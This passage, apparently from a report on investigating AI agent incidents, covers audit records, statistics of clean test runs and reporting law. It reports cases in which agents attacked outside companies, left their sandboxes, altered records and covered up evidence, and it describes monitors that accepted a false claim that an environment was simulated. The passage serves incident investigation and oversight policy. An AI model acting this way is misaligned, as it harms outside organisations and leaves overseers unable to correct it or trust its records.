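An auditor can therefore report that the dates help even if nobody knows why. The cause matters when someone has to choose a remedy for untested conditions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a simple filter that searches text for a forbidden pattern. The filter may be enough if the agent blundered, but an agent that was deliberately subverting its developer's controls would get around it, and the developer would need stronger and more expensive protection. Both agents might pass a test that contained only the original command.

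### Records for establishing what happened

Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for incident analysis that links each class of causal factor to the records an investigator would need. They borrow the approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators classify causes at several levels, from the unsafe act up to the organisation. The framework only generates hypotheses, which the investigator must test against the records.

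| Class of factor | What it covers | Possible factor in the lost budget | Records that bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, code around the model | A reward for not interrupting users | System prompt, logs of the surrounding code, documentation, change logs |
| Contextual factors | Task, tools, information | The vague request, the stale note, the missing dates | User's prompt, text the agent read, tool versions, permissions, errors and state |
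| Cognitive errors | Flaws in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | Treating a remark from March as current | Reasoning text, responses and actions |

Reasoning text, actions and timestamps are relevant to all three classes. For cognitive errors, the investigator has little other evidence, which is a problem because an agent's stated reasons can be misleading. The alternative is to reconstruct the run.

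Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in every incident report from what a developer should keep in case an investigator asks for it. Each report would name the model version, the tools and what they allowed the agent to do, and include logs with private material removed. The developer would keep complete logs of every component, a list of changes for each model version, and the state of each tool before, during and after the run. After a severe incident, investigators might also need to work with the model on the developer's premises.

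Public incident databases contain little of this information. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and one after a misidentified stop sign. A coarse classification could list both under the same harm and technical cause. Reporting is also hard to improve because organisations have no secure channel for sharing sensitive logs with each other, regulators may lack the expertise to read them, and companies are unsure what liability they take on by documenting a failure.

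Even with complete logs, investigators can overlook an incident. Anthropic's first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and relied on an AI-driven search, which missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged. This scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

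The scan's result is less reassuring the more incidents the scan would miss. A scan that missed half of all such incidents would have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four known ones, and the same chance of missing four unknown ones. The known incidents may also have been easier to recognise than others.

Logs are also less reliable if agents can tamper with them. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It wants companies to treat their logging and monitoring tools as critical to security.

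### How much clean runs can establish

Suppose engineers repair the budget assistant, rerun the task n times and see no wrong deletions. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If n independent runs produce no failures, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 150 clean runs, the limit is 2%. If each failure loses one file, a company whose users make 10,000 requests a month could still lose up to 200 files a month. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 3,000 clean runs. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or roughly 3% for 150 runs.

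The rule doesn't depend on any theory of why the assistant failed, but it requires independent runs. Suppose the engineers tested 15 folders ten times each, and each folder either always causes a wrong deletion or never does. Repeating a run then adds no information, so the engineers have in effect tested 15 cases, and the limit is nearly 20%.

The runs must also resemble real use. Let u be the share of real requests that differ from everything in the test. Because the test puts no limit on the failure rate for those requests, the most an auditor can claim is

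overall rate ≤ (1 − u) × 3/n + u

If the tests leave out 10% of cases (u = 10%), 150 clean runs put the upper limit on the failure rate at 11.8%, barely below the 12% rate before the repair. A million more clean runs would lower the limit only to about 10%. To lower it further, the engineers have to test the missing cases or have some reason to expect the assistant to handle them like the tested ones. A tested cause, such as the assistant ignoring how old a remark is, can provide that reason.

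Tests can differ greatly from actual use, as Anthropic's incidents show. The company had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that looked partly simulated and partly real and had no solution within its scope. Nothing in its audits before release indicated misbehaviour this severe. Models that suspect they are being tested may also behave differently, even when engineers have reproduced the conditions exactly.

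Some failures also occur before the usual tests begin. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo therefore recommends outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Apollo is working to become such an evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument about timing does not depend on that interest.

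### Testing a remedy without a diagnosis

A clean test after a repair means little unless the unrepaired system fails the same test. If an assistant used to delete the wrong file in 12% of runs, 150 clean runs would almost never happen without an improvement. If it used to do so in 0.1% of runs, it would pass all 150 runs 86% of the time without any repair. An auditor should therefore ask for the pre-repair failure rate on the same cases.

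An auditor who measures this way can show that a remedy works even when its makers can't explain the fault. Clubic reports that in the tests with flawed sandboxes, Anthropic's researchers added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the instructions. The models then left the sandbox 68% to 96% less often, although Mythos 5 still left it in nearly a quarter of scenarios.

Replaying old incidents against a new safeguard provides weaker evidence. Anthropic found that the classifiers supplied with one of its newer models would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. But a classifier that stops only 37% of such attacks would still stop all three about 5% of the time. Another monitor, which analyzed the models' reasoning after the run, would have missed the PyPI incident because it accepted the claim that the environment was simulated.

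Having someone try to defeat the safeguard is more informative. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system. They found several new vulnerabilities without needing an agreed explanation of any earlier incident.

### An audit of the Hugging Face attack

The same organisations had already investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they questioned how it had assembled the data and pointed out that the transcripts were incomplete.

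The investigators worked mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning text. They didn't have time to read all of it, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. One classifier was so poor at distinguishing two kinds of activity that they merged the categories. The agents under investigation had also altered small parts of some records.

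Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The models that did the analysis resembled those involved in the attack and often accepted the attackers' reasoning. People could check a random sample of the AI verdicts to show readers how far to trust the counts. If they found 20 errors in 100, the true error rate would probably be between 13% and 29%.

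Wijk and colleagues' most complete findings are about what happened. They estimate that roughly 1,200 agents communicated with one another and that about 700 took part in the attack, though their data missed a small fraction of the activity.

The investigation only partly explained why the agents attacked. Early accounts described an attempt to steal the solutions to a benchmark, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed to serve mainly to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. That purpose explains the choice of target, but not why training had produced agents that would attack an outside company for it. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training. The investigators also couldn't query the internal model mainly involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They could read the model's reasoning, but they couldn't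 change a sentence of it and test whether the model would still attack.

The investigation doesn't estimate how often such an attack would recur. It also doesn't assess OpenAI's planned fixes or how the company conducted its own inquiry, because both were out of scope.

Critics objected to these terms. The Indian Express points out that OpenAI set them, limited the investigation to the week of the attack although the episode had lasted two months, and let the researchers in for only a few days. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the investigators' private report had contained over 100. Some readers concluded that the report was not independent because OpenAI had so much editorial control.

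Wijk and colleagues reply that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they didn't want to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They say these considerations affected judgement calls in the drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims. They also credit OpenAI with supplying more data when asked.

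This defence justifies the redactions better than it justifies the scope. A reader can accept every finding about the week of the attack and still not know what in training led to the attack or whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

### What a root-cause investigation would require

METR had asked for much more a month earlier, in its 28 July 2026 proposal *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. It proposed inquiries that independent researchers would lead or review in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal's questions and the access the researchers would need.

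Investigators would establish which models took part in the misbehaviour and under what conditions, how their reasoning changed during the incident, whether they deceived people, and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. To understand the origin of the misbehaviour, they would ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened it, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would deal with the root causes.

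To answer them, investigators would need to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or use the original environments to reconstruct the incident
- interview staff
- search the training data with language models, for example to count similar incidents during training
- for the most thorough inquiries, retrain without parts of the data and measure the change.

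METR presents the retraining experiments as an addition, although nothing else on the list directly tests whether particular training data made a difference. It expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months and suggests a narrower one to publish the basic facts sooner.

Anthropic's agreement with METR partly achieves this. It covers the four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems and gives METR broad access, including to transcripts from outside the incident period. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. The initial term is eight weeks, with an option to extend, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

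While assembling transcripts to share under the agreement, Anthropic's staff noticed the runs that the first scan had missed, which contained the fourth incident. METR's list of updates still included no report on the incidents on 23 November 2026, but the list also omits the Hugging Face investigation, so a report could have appeared elsewhere.

Two reviews of Anthropic show how access and openness can conflict. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the Risk Report, and Anthropic did not use its rights to veto or redact their review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how much AI speeds up the company's research, drew on far more information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative.

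METR was free to disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that publishing the details could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason to redact them, but readers still have to take the conclusion largely on trust.

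Auditors' access may widen further. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR's researchers will be able to use Anthropic's internal systems much as employees do. Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide), Anthropic will pay for that work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, while an open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

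### What the law requires

Incident-reporting laws generally don't require a company to diagnose a failure before reporting it. They differ in how strong a link they require between the system and the harm, and in what the company must explain afterwards.

| Rule | What makes an incident reportable | What the company must say about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm, with at least a reasonable likelihood that the system led to it | It must investigate after reporting |
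| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious harm in which the model was directly or indirectly involved | A root cause analysis, which may follow the first report |
| California's SB 53 | An event in one of four listed categories | Nothing beyond a plain description |

Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". It must report no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, and sooner if the incident involves a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete report first.

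The causal link in this article is between the system and the harm. If screening software has probably rejected applicants unlawfully, the provider has to report that even if it does not know what in the model or its training was responsible. The provider investigates the cause after reporting. Before informing the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Without that rule, a quick repair could destroy the version that investigators need to rerun.

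The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. An office assistant that deletes a spreadsheet would probably not count as high-risk.

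Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to document and report serious incidents, which they can meet by following the voluntary code of practice. Ezell and colleagues quote the code's third draft, which asked for a root cause analysis describing, "as far as possible", the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them. The final text of July 2025 keeps the root cause analysis but lets developers leave it out of the initial report. The code comes closest of the three rules to demanding a cause, but a developer that has searched and found only contributing factors can still report those.

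SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an authority within 24 hours. The report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

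Whether an event counts as an incident can depend on what it caused. Loss of control over a model and theft of its weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. An attack on another company's computers that injures nobody may therefore fall outside both categories. It could still qualify if the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe, or if the damage was itself catastrophic.

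None of these rules provides for sending an investigator. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. As far as they know, everyone who examined it did so with OpenAI's consent. They propose a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which can compel evidence after a plane crash and require operators to preserve wreckage and records. Such a body could obtain transcripts or a model that a company refused to share, but in some cases all the evidence would still fit several explanations.

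### Evidence for returning a system to service

A company that wants to bring back the budget assistant should first decide how much harm it can accept. Suppose users make 10,000 deletion requests a month and the company will tolerate about five permanent losses, a rate of 0.05%. Showing that the assistant meets this limit by testing the assistant alone would take 6,000 clean runs.

The company can reach the target with fewer tests if it adds a backup that the assistant cannot touch. After 150 clean runs, the upper limit on wrong deletions is 2%. After 300 successful restorations, the upper limit on failed restorations is 1%. Multiplying the two gives 0.02%, or two permanent losses a month. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the auditor can be at least 90% confident that both hold. The multiplication assumes that restorations don't fail more often after wrong deletions. The engineers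 should check this by restoring files that the assistant has deleted.

The assistant could then return in stages. At first, a person would review every deletion before it took effect, so real requests would supply the cases the tests had left out. If the reviewers found no wrong choice in 3,000 deletions, the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.1% for the current model, instructions and users. The count would restart with each new model version. The company should decide in advance how many errors would make it withdraw the assistant, because it will be tempted to excuse the first few.

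A company can't build up such a count for an agent that has attacked outside systems, since a single failure in real use may be unacceptable. It would need to show that the old model still attacks in a replay of the incident and that the repaired one doesn't, across many variations of the evidence and the instructions. It would also need people with no stake in the result to try to break the containment, and an outside investigator to confirm that the records are complete.

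If the cause is still unknown, the system should be allowed to operate only under the conditions that the tests covered. The budget assistant could go back to deleting spreadsheets in folders with dated listings and working backups, but it would have to ask before deleting a contract.
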